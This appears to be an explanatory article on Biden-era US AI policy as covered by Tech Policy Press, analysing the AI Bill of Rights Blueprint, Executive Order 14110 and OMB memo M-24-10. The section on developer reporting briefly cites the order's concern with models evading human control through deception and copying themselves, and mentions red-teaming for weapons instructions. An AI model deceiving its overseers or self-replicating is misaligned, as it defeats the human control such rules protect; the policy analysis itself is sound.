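# Tech Policy Press on Biden-Era Federal AI Policy and Executive Order 14110

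## Tech Policy Press and the three federal documents

Tech Policy Press is an American nonprofit publication about technology and democracy. From 2022, it followed the Biden administration's attempts to set rules for artificial intelligence (AI) in articles, podcasts and interviews. Three documents contained much of that policy. The Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights set out protections for people affected by automated decisions. Executive Order 14110 directed federal agencies on AI across the economy and in national security. Memorandum M-24-10 governed the agencies' own use of AI. Much of the argument over the documents concerns how much weight the administration gave to each of two recurring worries: that automated systems already treat people unfairly, and that the most powerful models could one day help someone do large-scale damage.

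Justin Hendrix and Bryan Jones founded Tech Policy Press and, along with small donors, provided most of its initial funding, according to the outlet's *About Us* page. They incorporated it in Texas as Protego Press, and it holds 501(c)(3) status, the tax category for American charities. Intellispect's *Protego Press*, a profile compiled from tax filings, lists 2019 as the founding year, while the outlet's LinkedIn profile lists 2020. Its stated purpose is to "advance a pro-democracy movement in tech and tech policy", which is a political commitment of a sort but implies very little about how a government should regulate AI.

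Hendrix is chief executive and editor of Tech Policy Press. He was previously executive director of NYC Media Lab and spent more than a decade at *The Economist*, including as vice president for business development and innovation, according to his Tech Policy Press staff biography, *Justin Hendrix*. Tech Policy Press hired its first staff in 2023, according to *Top 25 Most Read Pieces on Tech Policy Press in 2023* (Hendrix, Lennett and colleagues, 2023), and tax data for that year show three employees and revenue of about $500,000. Hendrix's October 2022 interview about the Blueprint predates those hires.

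### The documents in order

- 4 October 2022: the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) published the Blueprint, a 73-page white paper built around five principles for protecting people from harmful automated systems.
- 30 October 2023: Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which gave more than 50 federal entities over 100 specific tasks, by the count of two Congressional Research Service analysts, Harris and Jaikaran (2024), in *Highlights of the 2023 Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence for Congress*.
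- 28 March 2024: the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets rules for how federal agencies operate, issued M-24-10, with minimum safeguards for government uses of AI that affect people's rights or safety.

The Blueprint "informed" the executive order, Hendrix (2025) wrote in *A Conversation with Dr. Alondra Nelson on AI and Democracy*, his interview with the official who had led the work on the Blueprint. Section 10 of the order instructed OMB's director to give agencies guidance on AI, and OMB issued M-24-10 in response, as Federal Budget IQ's *OMB Imposes Comprehensive AI Use, Procurement, and Risk Management Requirements* explains. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

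### What each kind of document can do

The Blueprint was a White House white paper and not legally binding. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University computer scientist who had helped write it during 15 months as an OSTP adviser, told Hendrix (2022) in *Unpacking the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, "We don't make laws. We don't make regulations." He said OSTP staff could not even talk to a regulator such as the Federal Trade Commission without lawyers in the room. A later administration can ignore such a paper without repealing it. The Blueprint's influence therefore depended on others adopting its ideas, and Venkatasubramanian hoped that state legislators and federal agencies would write them into their own rules.

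An executive order is binding, but mainly inside the government. It is a president's written instruction to the executive branch, and it must rest on a power that the Constitution or an act of Congress already provides. Biden's order, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), opens with the usual claim to "the authority vested in me as President by the Constitution and the laws". Digiday, a trade publication on media and marketing, noted at the time that the order could therefore draw only on "current laws and existing authorities".

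The law firm White & Case told its clients in *Biden Executive Order seeks to govern the “promise and peril” of AI* that the order applied "primarily and most immediately to federal agencies" but also had an important provision for developers of foundation models, the broadly capable systems on which other products run. To impose duties on these private companies, Biden invoked the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute about industry and national defence, as Bloomberg Law's *Biden’s AI Order Taps Cold War Crisis Powers for Tech Oversight* (2023) reported. The duties therefore depended on authority from Congress and could go no further than the act allowed. A company that thought Biden had exceeded that authority could have challenged him in court.

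Any later president can undo an executive order by signing another one. Two specialists quoted in *Experts React* (2023), from the online law and security journal Just Security, saw this as the order's main structural weakness. Paul Barrett, of New York University's Center for Business and Human Rights, warned that a president's instructions to agencies are "vulnerable to reversal by a successor" and lack the breadth and enforcement powers of good legislation. Bishop Garrison, of George Mason University's law school, said the "largest issue" with the order was that it lacked the strength and resilience of a statute. Biden's successor revoked the order less than 15 months after it was signed.

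An OMB memorandum ranks below an executive order. It tells agencies how to carry out their work, and M-24-10 applied to all executive branch agencies except where it specifically said otherwise, with some duties falling only on named groups of them, according to the health information association AHIMA in *Office of Management and Budget Memorandum* (2024). The law firm Crowell & Moring explained in *OMB Releases Final Guidance Memo on the Government's Use of AI* that agencies had until 1 December 2024 to adopt the required practices for covered uses or stop using the AI, subject to limited exclusions and extensions. The memorandum did very little outside the federal agencies it covered. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) objected that it offered no protection against abuses of AI by state agencies, even those that receive federal funds. It would affect companies mostly as suppliers,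 when agencies had to ask harder questions about their products. OMB can replace a memorandum with a new one without a vote in Congress.

A statute is the strongest of the four instruments. Congress passes it and the president signs it, or Congress overrides a veto. It can bind companies and state governments as well as federal agencies, and penalize those who disobey. A new president cannot cancel it, though Congress can amend or repeal it and a court can strike it down.

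Alex Engler, then a fellow at the Brookings Institution, gave Hendrix an example of a gap in federal authority. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission enforces federal law against discrimination in hiring, and HireVue sells software that employers use to screen candidates. If the software discriminates, Engler said, the commission can act against the employers that use it but not against HireVue, because the commission's authority does not extend to vendors. Neither a white paper nor an executive order can give the commission a power that Congress withheld. Venkatasubramanian pointed out a partial workaround. The Labor Department can put conditions on firms that hold federal contracts and so influence how they hire, though this works only on companies that want the government's business.

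Engler thought the White House could do nothing about search engines, online platforms and large recommender systems except press Congress to act. Congress had still passed no comprehensive AI law when Garrison wrote in November 2023, so the new protections in all three documents relied on executive authority or on older statutes written for other purposes.

### Two families of protection

Rights-based protections guard people against harm from automated decisions. If a bank's software rejects a family's mortgage application, these protections might require the bank to tell the family that software made the decision, check whether the software treats Black applicants worse than white applicants with similar finances, and let the family make its case to a person. Engler told Hendrix that many of the models used in property appraisal, mortgages and car loans are far simpler than the famous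 image and text generators and may not feel like AI to some people, but are "enormously consequential".

Frontier-model safety provisions are rules for the developers of the most capable models, aimed at dangers such as weapons or large cyberattacks. For example, a company about to release a chatbot might hire specialists to try to get instructions for a chemical weapon out of it, which is known as red-teaming, and a rule would require the company to give the government the results. Executive Order 14110 imposed roughly this kind of duty, requiring makers of especially large, widely applicable models to disclose details of their training, cybersecurity and safety tests, Bloomberg Law reported. A voluntary version of the idea has continued since that order ended. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*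 (2026) describes as the latest in a series on AI and cybersecurity. It asks companies to voluntarily submit their most powerful models for government testing up to 30 days before release, according to NHPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026).

The two families of rules differ in what triggers them. The first applies when a system is used on people. Venkatasubramanian said the Blueprint covers a system if it is automated and affects people's rights, opportunities or access to services, whatever the underlying technology. The second applies when a model has certain capabilities, which can matter before anyone uses it. A rule about frontier models would therefore not cover a crude scoring formula that denies people housing. A model able to help with a chemical weapon might never be used to decide anyone's mortgage, so it could fall outside the first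 family. Testing and disclosure serve both purposes, so the families overlap more in their methods than in the systems they target.

The term "safety-impacting" AI in M-24-10 can be confusing because it has little to do with frontier models as such. The memo, OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), addresses risks that arise when an agency relies on AI in its decisions and actions. Whether a system is "safety-impacting" or "rights-impacting" therefore depends on how an agency uses it, and even a modest program could fall into either class.

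### Whose opinion counts as the outlet's

Tech Policy Press does not appear to publish editorials in its own name. Its *Contributor Guidelines* invite two kinds of article, "Analysis" and "Perspective", and do not mention unsigned editorials. They also state that the views in an article are the author's and do not necessarily reflect those of the outlet, its board or its masthead. Hendrix's biography also says that his opinions are his own. Strictly speaking, then, Tech Policy Press has no official position on the Blueprint, the order or the memorandum. The available evidence is what particular people wrote or said, and some of it is much stronger than the rest.

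Hendrix's signed statements are the best evidence of what the outlet's leadership thinks, because he co-founded Tech Policy Press and edits it. His clearest statement on the executive order appeared elsewhere, in Just Security's November 2023 collection of comments. He observed that Biden had given tasks to nearly every agency in Washington, then added, "But it is primarily a national security order." Readers cannot assume that his co-founder or staff agreed.

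Hendrix's interview questions call for far more caution than his writing, because an interviewer often states a premise so that the guest can dispute it. In the 2022 conversation he suggested that the Blueprint was "really targeted at the federal government itself", and Venkatasubramanian replied that its scope was broader. Later Hendrix read out criticism from *WIRED* and the technology site Protocol and asked his guests to respond, which doesn't show that he agreed with it. In 2025 he remarked to Alondra Nelson that there was "a different sheriff in town". She noted that members of the Trump administration had used a similar phrase, and objected that it cast democratic government as punitive policing. After another exchange in that interview, Hendrix called his own question "tortured" and said it had drawn out just the kind of answer he was looking for. Such questions are good evidence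 of what he thought worth discussing. He occasionally expressed an opinion, as when he told his 2022 guests that he supposed they were as frustrated as he might sound about Congress's inability to pass reforms. Such remarks are some evidence of his views, but weaker evidence than his written statements.

Contributors' articles give some indication of what the editors thought worth publishing, but publication does not amount to endorsement. According to its guidelines, the outlet receives far more submissions than it can publish and has sole discretion over which to run. In early December 2023, it published David Evan Harris's "How to Regulate Unsecured 'Open-Source' AI: No Exemptions" and Margaret Mitchell's "The Pillars of a Rights-Based Approach to AI Development" on consecutive days. Hendrix and colleagues counted more than 200 contributors that year, too many to treat as sharing a single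 view.

*White House AI Executive Order Takes On Complexity of Content Integrity Issues*, by the Stanford researchers Renée DiResta and Willner, argues that on synthetic media (machine-made images, audio and text) the order "overemphasizes technical solutions" such as detection and labelling. DiResta was on the outlet's board, and Hendrix made much the same criticism in Just Security, writing that watermarks and detection tools would never be reliable at scale. Their agreement makes it likely that the opinion was common among people close to the publication, but it is still the opinion of three people on one part of the order. Staff reporting, such as Miller's (2023) round-up of that week's AI policy news, *AI Orders and Summits and Forums, Oh My!*, is useful mainly for what happened and when.

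Guests' answers are the weakest evidence of the outlet's view, but they are often the most informative about the documents. Venkatasubramanian helped draft the Blueprint, so he could explain what its drafters meant but also had a stake in defending it. Some pieces mix guests' words with the staff's. For *Reflections at the Edge of Democracy and Tech* (Jahangir, Jackson and Hendrix, 2025), three of the outlet's journalists put questions to a dozen experts and wrote short introductions to the replies. One of the experts, Alexandra Reeve Givens of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, said that work on AI's current harms and work on its long-term harms "can't be pitted against each other". Her statement bears directly on the balance between rights and frontier safety, but it is evidence of her view rather than the outlet's. The claim in the introduction above it, that governments'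 rush to adopt AI was displacing concern for digital and human rights, is the journalists' own, though they were partly summarising what the experts had told them.

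## The 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights

Tech Policy Press's fullest account of the Blueprint appears to be Hendrix's interview with Venkatasubramanian and Engler, published on 11 October 2022, a week after the White House released the document. Venkatasubramanian had worked on the Blueprint at OSTP before leaving that August. Engler was an outside observer who had just published a mixed assessment, *The AI Bill of Rights Makes Uneven Progress on Algorithmic Protections*, on the legal site Lawfare. Both men broadly supported the Blueprint, so the harshest criticism in the conversation came from press articles that Hendrix put to them.

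### How OSTP wrote it

The project became public on 8 October 2021, when OSTP's two senior officials, Lander and Nelson, made the case for it in the *WIRED* article *Americans Need a Bill of Rights for an AI-Powered World*. Venkatasubramanian told Hendrix that the article laid out the plan to go beyond very general principles and add specific steps for putting them into practice.

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy then spent a year consulting. According to the appendix to its *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022), the office held six panel discussions with outside organisations, on subjects from criminal justice to health care. It received 130 responses to a public request for information on biometric technologies such as facial recognition, and more than 300 people attended two listening sessions on the same subject. Staff also met civil rights groups, labour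 groups and companies including Google, Meta and Microsoft. Venkatasubramanian particularly remembered a group of high school students campaigning on the subject.

The drafters also tested ideas with agencies as they wrote, and Venkatasubramanian said it took time to make sure everyone in government was comfortable with the text. Some initially asked why the drafters were so negative about technology. He answered by comparing the Blueprint's protections to seat belts, which don't make cars worse and let people drive more, and faster, in safety.

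Engler thought the Blueprint filled a gap. The first Trump administration had put a lot of money and attention into AI, he said, but had never dealt broadly with the harm algorithms could do to civil liberties. He sympathised with people who were tired of AI ethics statements, but argued that "it is fundamentally different when the White House does it."

### The five principles

The principles themselves take up only a few pages, and each is addressed to the person on the receiving end of an automated system:

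- **Safe and effective systems.** Developers should test a system before they deploy it, monitor it afterwards, and be willing to withdraw it. One of OSTP's examples is a model for predicting sepsis, in use at hundreds of hospitals, which an independent study found to be less accurate than its designer claimed and prone to false alarms.
- **Algorithmic discrimination protections.** Designers should check whether a system treats people worse because of race, sex, disability or another legally protected trait. They should also guard against proxies, meaning data such as a postcode that can stand in for race.
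- **Data privacy.** A system should collect only the data it strictly needs. Schools, employers and landlords should not use continuous surveillance where it is likely to limit people's rights or opportunities.
- **Notice and explanation.** People should know that an automated system is in use, and how and why it contributed to a decision about them.
- **Human alternatives, consideration and fallback.** People should be able to opt out where appropriate, and to reach a person who can fix mistakes. In one of OSTP's cases, hospital software confused a woman's medication history with her dog's. She tracked down the error, but her doctors were afraid to override the system, and she went without pain relief.

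Venkatasubramanian found it a little surprising that anyone had to spell these things out. Most of the 73 pages are a "technical companion", which explains why each principle matters and what people should expect of a system, and gives examples of the principle in practice. Some expectations are quite detailed. For example, an organisation that offers human review should publish the average and maximum waiting times for it.

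### A test based on effects

A set of protections for "AI" would normally begin by defining AI. OSTP used a two-part test instead.

The Blueprint applies to systems that meet two conditions. First, the system must be automated. The definition covers any software or process that uses computation to determine outcomes, make or aid decisions, collect data, or otherwise interact with people. It excludes "passive computing infrastructure" such as web hosting, which does not influence decisions. Second, the system must be one that could "meaningfully impact" the public's rights, opportunities or access to critical resources and services. Rights include privacy, voting and freedom from discrimination. Opportunities include education, housing, credit and jobs, and critical services include health care and government benefits.

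A simple program for valuing homes might multiply floor area by a price per square metre, adjust for the neighbourhood, and give the lender a figure. A statistician could build it in a spreadsheet, and many people would not call it AI. It still passes the first part of the test, because it uses computation to aid a decision. It passes the second because its errors can affect whether a family can buy a home. For example, a family might agree to pay $300,000 for a house when the bank will lend 80% of the price or of the appraised value, whichever is lower. If the program values the house at $300,000, the family can borrow $240,000 and needs $60,000 in cash. If it wrongly values the house at $270,000, the loan falls to $216,000 and the family needs $84,000. That 10% error adds $24,000 to the cash the family needs, and they may lose the house as a result. A hobbyist's program that used the same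 arithmetic to price antique clocks would normally fail the second part.

The valuation program is therefore in scope, and the appendix lists automated home valuation for mortgages among its examples. The principles on notice and human review then apply. The lender or developer should also compare the program's errors across neighbourhoods because, as Engler noted in Lawfare, models of this type are known to make larger errors in predominantly Black ones.

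Both guests saw the lack of a definition of AI as a strength. Engler pointed out that the European Union had debated its AI Act for more than a year without agreeing on a final definition. Venkatasubramanian thought the EU had made "a big mistake" by trying. He said that anyone with a stake in a definition will fight over it, and that OSTP had already experienced this when it took a broad view of biometrics and people objected that it had ignored the accepted meaning. The popularity of the label "AI" also changes. Researchers once avoided it and said they worked on computer vision or machine learning. An organisation can still call logistic regression, a standard statistical method, AI to sell a product or something else to avoid questions.

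Under this test, a company could still argue that its product's effects were too slight to count, because OSTP set no threshold for "meaningfully". But that argument would be about what happens to people, which is what Venkatasubramanian wanted the debate to be about. He said the government can legitimately ask "who's hurting".

### Relying on existing regulators

The Blueprint created no new regulator. Under the administration's sectoral approach, each agency would deal with algorithms in the field it already oversaw. Engler defended this approach in Lawfare, arguing that an agency can treat software as one part of a larger problem. A federal plan on unfair property appraisal, led by the housing department, called for regulation of valuation models, but he told Hendrix that it also had to consider human appraisers and their licensing. He said every serious algorithmic harm he had looked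 at involved both software and people.

The weakness of the approach is that agencies' powers come from older laws and don't always match the way companies now work. This was true even in hiring, which Venkatasubramanian considered one of the areas government understood best. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission could bring a case against an employer for using a discriminatory product but could not act against the software vendor, so the vendor's other customers could go on using it. The Labor Department's Office of Federal Contract Compliance Programs could issue hiring guidelines for federal contractors, which might change what those employers were willing to buy and so put indirect pressure on the vendor.

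The agencies also differed in their power to collect information. Engler said that the Federal Trade Commission could demand data from companies, and had done so with payment firms such as Venmo, while the employment commission had no comparable power to survey its market. He hoped that the people working on the Blueprint would identify such mismatches and report them to the president or Congress.

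Few agencies had worked out what authority they had over AI. In December 2020 OMB had told them to document how their existing authority applied to it. According to Engler's article, only the Department of Health and Human Services gave a meaningful answer. It listed 12 statutes that gave it authority over AI systems, along with the information it was collecting and the emerging uses it was watching, mostly in detecting illness. The departments of Education, Labor, Justice and Transportation were among those that did not respond. The Environmental Protection Agency reported no relevant authority, although it had regulated air quality models since 1978.

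In the interview, Engler was reluctant to call this a failure, because the request came from an outgoing administration and the new officials had their own priorities. Venkatasubramanian was blunter, saying, "There was a schedule and they didn't deliver on schedule." He also blamed the questions for being so basic that agencies could get away with basic answers. The episode raises doubts about a strategy that depended on agencies taking the initiative. A separate request, for lists of the AI that agencies used, also produced thin results.

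### The dispute over non-binding principles

Hendrix asked his guests about two critical articles. Khari Johnson of *WIRED* had objected that the Blueprint was aimed at the federal government, was not binding, and left out the large technology companies. Johnson called it "toothless against Big Tech" in a passage that Common Dreams' *AI Bill of Rights* (2022) quoted. According to the headline of the other article, by Kate Kaye of Protocol, the document lacked specific recommendations for AI rules.

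Venkatasubramanian accepted that the Blueprint had no legal force and didn't blame critics for saying so. But he thought the criticism was "a limiting view of what this can be", because a push for legislation might have produced nothing. Engler had already responded to the same criticism in Lawfare, writing that OSTP's work "was never going to have teeth" and that enforcement would come from the agencies. He had some evidence for this. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, for instance, had said that a lender must explain why it refused someone credit even if an AI system made the decision. But the bureau's authority came from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, not the Blueprint.

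Johnson was right that the Blueprint had no power over large companies, and neither guest really disputed it. Engler replied that the White House had no such power. The claim that the document was aimed at the federal government is weaker, since OSTP addressed the technical companion to governments at all levels and "companies of all sizes". Kaye's headline is about half right, because the companion gives plenty of specific advice to people who build or use automated systems but does not tell particular agencies which rules to write, or by when. Engler made a similar complaint in his article, where he wanted a list of next steps for the White House.

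Venkatasubramanian also conceded that the name had raised expectations. He told Hendrix that promising a bill of rights and delivering a large advisory document was "probably a communications error". Americans know the Bill of Rights as constitutional guarantees they can enforce in court, but the Blueprint's legal disclaimer states that the document creates no legal right and "does not constitute U.S. government policy". He said only that OSTP staff "may have had one or two discussions" about the title.

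Haven (2022), in *How to Read the White House's Blueprint*, took a more favourable view and treated the document as a "national values statement" that could guide policy. OSTP had consulted her organisation, the research institute Data & Society, among others. A year later, Data & Society (2023) pointed to some influence, including a California executive order on generative AI and a Department of Veterans Affairs framework that incorporated the principles. The Blueprint's definition of algorithmic discrimination also reappeared almost word for word in a 2023 presidential order on racial equity, according to a Fast Company article quoted in CCC Blog's *Former Council Member Suresh Venkatasubramanian Featured in Article for His Role* (2023). Officials did borrow from the text, as its drafters had hoped, but this does not show that anyone was treated more fairly.

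In a letter published by the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT, 2023), advocacy groups that supported the Blueprint asked Biden to use his forthcoming executive order to make its principles binding on every federal agency, contractor and grantee. Axios' *The Coming Clash over AI Executive Orders* (2023) reported in August that industry groups disagreed about the idea.

### Gaps, and the wait for Congress

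Engler's largest concern was law enforcement. The disclaimer states that the principles do not limit any lawful activity of a government agency, including policing and intelligence work, and that notice may be inappropriate where it would expose sources or methods. Engler wrote in Lawfare that the non-binding principles were "especially nonbinding to law enforcement", and noted that no law enforcement representative had spoken at the launch. Venkatasubramanian shared the worry and gave Hendrix the example of software that picks out one person's DNA from a mixture. Police may use such tools during an investigation, long before a court would examine the evidence, and he saw "very little governance" of them.

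Engler named other gaps in the agencies' plans. He found nothing on the algorithms that help determine what many students pay for college, and no clear approach to life or car insurance. The Labor Department's only project on workplace monitoring concerned the surveillance of employees trying to organise a union.

Near the end, Hendrix expressed frustration with Congress, saying that much of the administration's agenda needed new statutes. He suggested that the good ideas, the blueprint and the way forward might be called "best laid plans."

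Venkatasubramanian saw no point in "waiting for one big thing to happen" and preferred to work through state laws, agency guidance and voluntary commitments. Engler thought regulators could adapt old protections in hiring, health care and lending to new technology without waiting for Congress, and that this work got far less attention than it deserved. He thought newer problems, such as data privacy and much of what happens on social media, probably needed legislation. He had some hope that a federal privacy bill, the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, would pass by the end of 2022.

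It did not pass. Four years later, Marwick's *A New Agenda for Tech Regulation Beyond AI* (2026), published in Tech Policy Press, still urged Congress to adopt a comprehensive privacy law. Hendrix's frustration would apply equally to AI safety. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), which he co-wrote, reported that Republican senators had blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills.

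### Before ChatGPT

Venkatasubramanian told Hendrix that he deliberately spoke of automated systems rather than AI because what people called AI in October 2022 "could change by November, 2022". OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November. The scope test still works after that change, because it covers a landlord who screens tenants with a chatbot as well as one who uses a scoring formula.

The Blueprint has no frontier-model safety provisions. Its principle of safe and effective systems calls for testing before deployment and protection against foreseeable misuse, and the Blueprint's examples of covered systems include electrical grid controls. But OSTP did not single out the most capable models, propose that their developers report test results to the government, or discuss whether a model might help someone build a weapon. Engler cited the image generator DALL-E and the language model GPT-3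 as examples of cutting-edge AI. The appendix lists dozens of companies and organisations that OSTP met while preparing the Blueprint, including DeepMind but not OpenAI or Anthropic.

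## Executive Order 14110: model safety, civil rights and national security

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 a year after the Blueprint and eleven months after the release of ChatGPT. The order contains both kinds of protection. Section 4 deals with the most capable models, along with weapons, cyberattacks and critical infrastructure. Sections 6 to 9 deal with workers, civil rights, consumers and privacy. These sections differ considerably in who had to comply with them, which matters for judging Hendrix's remark that the order was "primarily a national security order".

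### What developers had to report

Section 4.2 gave the Commerce Secretary 90 days to require reports from companies developing, or showing an intent to develop, a potential "dual-use foundation model". The text printed in the Federal Register defined this as a broadly trained, general-purpose model with at least tens of billions of parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. The model also had to perform very well at tasks that posed a serious risk to security or public health, or be easy to modify so that it did. The order's examples were helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws in a wide range of targets, and evading human control through deception. A model met the definition even if it had safeguards to keep users from its dangerous abilities.

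Such a company had to keep the government informed about:

- any training it was doing or planning, and how it protected that process against sophisticated attackers
- who owned and held the model's weights (the learned numbers themselves), and how it secured them
- how the model performed in red-team tests, and what the company had done to make it safer.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, had 270 days to write guidance for the tests. Until it did, companies had to report the results of any tests they had run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of software to influence real or virtual events, and a model's ability to copy itself. Discrimination is not on that list, even though the order's definition of red-teaming mentions "harmful or discriminatory outputs". Anyone who acquired or built a very large computing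 cluster also had to report its location and computing power.

Section 4.2 imposed a duty to disclose, but it set no safety standard for models and gave officials no power to block a release.

The Commerce Department already used the Defense Production Act, the legal basis for the duty, to survey companies about the industries that national defence depends on. The order in effect told the department to survey AI developers too.

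### The 10^26 threshold

Before training a model, a developer cannot know everything it will be able to do but can estimate how much computing the training will take. Until the Commerce Secretary set other conditions, the order applied the duty to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or individual calculations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower.

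A common rule of thumb estimates the total:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word. The 6 comes from roughly two operations per parameter to process each token and four more to learn from it. Suppose a company trains a model with one trillion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. The total is 6 × 10^12 × 15 × 10^12, or 9 × 10^25 operations, just below the threshold. With 17 trillion tokens, the total is 1.02 × 10^26, just above it, and the company must report.

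The second model has seen about 13% more text than the first. It would probably be a little better, but nobody would expect it to be dangerous if the first was harmless. The threshold is a proxy that gets worse over time, because better training methods let developers build equally capable models with less computing, though the order told the Commerce Secretary to update the conditions regularly. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from Barrett's own institution, the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, later called Trump's June 2026 order a "sturdier foundation for model review" than Biden's because it provided for a government benchmark to measure when a model had become dangerous.

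The order set a separate threshold for computing clusters at a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second. A cluster running at that speed would take about eleven and a half days to perform 10^26 operations.

### A rule that stayed a proposal

The Commerce Department started collecting information before it had a permanent rule. In January 2024 Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said the department was using the Defense Production Act to make companies report "every time they train a new large language model" and share their safety data. The White House counted the requirement as implemented, but Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) marked it "in progress" in its line-by-line tracker of the order, partly because the department had not disclosed which companies had to comply.

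In September 2024, the department proposed a formal rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), and asked for comments. It appears never to have finished the rule. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, lists it as proposed but not enacted, based on a copy collected that November. Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The reporting duty operated for a time through surveys, but outsiders learned very little about who answered them or what they reported.

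### Workers, civil rights, consumers and privacy

Sections 6 to 9 mostly directed federal agencies to conduct studies and write guidance. Under section 6, the Labor Department had 180 days to publish best practices for employers on job losses, working conditions and the data they collect about staff. Other agencies then had to "consider" encouraging their adoption. The department also had to make clear that employers who monitor workers with AI must still pay them for all the hours they work, which the Fair Labor Standards Act already required.

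Section 7, on civil rights, gave the Justice Department a year to report on AI in sentencing, parole, bail, police surveillance and predictive policing. The Department of Health and Human Services had to plan for the algorithms that states use to administer benefits, including ways for people to appeal to a human reviewer. The Labor Department had to publish guidance for federal contractors on discrimination in hiring. Venkatasubramanian had told Hendrix in 2022 about this indirect way to reach employers.

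The order also addresses the home-valuation programs that worried Engler, but section 7.3 only encourages two regulators, the Federal Housing Finance Agency and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, to consider requiring the firms they oversee to check for bias. The wording is weak for a legal reason: the order's definition of an "agency" excludes independent regulators, which presidents have traditionally not commanded directly. On tenant-screening software, the housing department "shall" issue guidance within 180 days, while the consumer bureau "is encouraged to".

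The consumer provisions in section 8 also began by encouraging independent regulators to consider using their full powers against fraud, discrimination and threats to privacy. The health department had firmer instructions, including to set up a programme to track clinical errors caused by AI. Section 9, on privacy, dealt mostly with how the government itself handles data, and did not require any company to collect less of it. OMB had to identify the personal information that agencies buy from data brokers, and NIST had to write guidelines on differential privacy, a mathematical way to share facts about a group while limiting what they reveal about any one person.

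### Was it a national security order?

Hendrix gave no reasons for his judgment in Just Security. The site linked to a longer analysis by him, but it could not be found, so his reasons are unknown.

Safety and security provisions made up a minority of the order by two counts. Stanford HAI's *By the Numbers* (2023) found 150 requirements, of which 23, or 15%, concerned safety testing, critical infrastructure, cybersecurity and weapons of mass destruction. Almost as many, 21, concerned recruiting AI specialists into government. *EO on AI*, a list by the advocacy group Public Citizen, divides the order into 112 tasks. It puts 28 under safety and security, including four on labelling and authenticating content, and 32 under workers, civil rights, consumers and privacy. Most of the rest concern innovation and the government's own use of AI.

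Vivek Chilukuri, of the think tank CNAS, also read the order differently from Hendrix. He told Schneider, in *AI Executive Order*, that most of its eight guiding principles "have to do with rights, privacy, civil liberties, and safety". That is a majority only if safety is included, because only four of the eight, on workers, civil rights, consumers and privacy, are about protecting people in the Blueprint's sense.

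Hendrix's argument is much stronger on binding force. Axios called the testing requirements in section 4 the order's "most significant and most stringent provision". The same section contains the other clear attempt to compel private companies. It relied on the president's emergency economic powers and directed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models. Sections 6 to 9 placed no comparable new duty on companies.

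The requirements in section 4 were also more likely to have deadlines. Stanford HAI found that 90% of them did, compared with 64% of those on civil rights and 50% of those on workers and on privacy. Its researchers had found that agencies verifiably carried out tasks with deadlines in earlier AI orders at a considerably higher rate than tasks without them. Some of the difference in deadlines may reflect the type of work, since enforcing civil rights law has no natural end date.

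Hendrix was right about where the order was strongest, but not about what most of it was for. Its emphasis on security may partly reflect the powers Congress had already given Biden, so it is ambiguous evidence of his priorities. The statutes he used to compel companies were about defence and emergencies, and he had no obvious equivalent for making a software vendor disclose how often its product turned down Black tenants.

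Barrett, on the same Just Security panel, found "a lot to like" in the order and thought it showed that the administration wanted to avoid repeating Washington's long neglect of social media. But the order tried to address almost every imaginable risk, and he feared that dangers "present in the here and now" would not come first. He wanted immediate attention to deepfakes, political misinformation and the kinds of fraud that the Federal Trade Commission could already investigate. Quoting a report from his centre, he argued that rules for today's hazards were also the best preparation for any existential threat.

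Barrett's complaint is compatible with Hendrix's description, and the pattern of deadlines gives it some support. The complaint is less fair on fraud, because Biden could encourage the Federal Trade Commission to act but could not order it to. Barrett (2026) kept to this view in *Making Sense of AI Dread?*, telling Tech Policy Press readers to treat technology executives' apocalyptic talk as a "misdirection play".

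### Watermarks and detectors

Hendrix's other criticism concerned section 4.5, on synthetic content. A watermark is information embedded in a machine-made image, recording or text to identify its source. A detector looks for signs of machine generation in the content itself. The order did not require AI companies to use either. It gave the Commerce Department 240 days to report on the available tools and another 180 to write guidance, after which OMB had 180 more to tell agencies how to label the government's own content. If officials had used all the time allowed, they would have finished in June 2025, five months after Trump revoked the order.

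Hendrix gave no argument in Just Security for his view that such tools would never be reliable at scale, but arithmetic shows the difficulty. If users post a million images a day on a platform, 10,000 of them synthetic, and a detector correctly classifies 99% of each kind, it catches 9,900 of the fakes but also flags 9,900 of the 990,000 real images. Half of the images it flags are therefore real.

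Julie Owono, of the digital rights group Internet Sans Frontières, was more hopeful on the same panel. She thought the order might push companies and government towards a comprehensive way to establish where content came from.

The fuller argument, co-written by a member of the outlet's board, appeared in Tech Policy Press on 1 November 2023, two days after Biden signed the order. DiResta and Willner called themselves strong proponents of watermarking, and Willner had recently run trust and safety at OpenAI. Their main objection was that many of the worst harms, especially sexual images of children and intimate images made without consent, came from people using open-source models, who would not add watermarks.

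They also expected partial adoption to mislead the public. Once people get used to seeing labels on synthetic images, they may take an unlabelled fake for a real photograph. They may also take a real photograph for a fake if it lacks a certificate, which older cameras and many publishers won't issue. Viewers would then face synthetic content with and without watermarks, and real content with and without certificates. They pointed to the Israel–Hamas war, in which an AI detector's mistake had already led people to dismiss authentic images of atrocities as fakes. They thought the most important defence was a public trained to think critically, and said the order had left education out.

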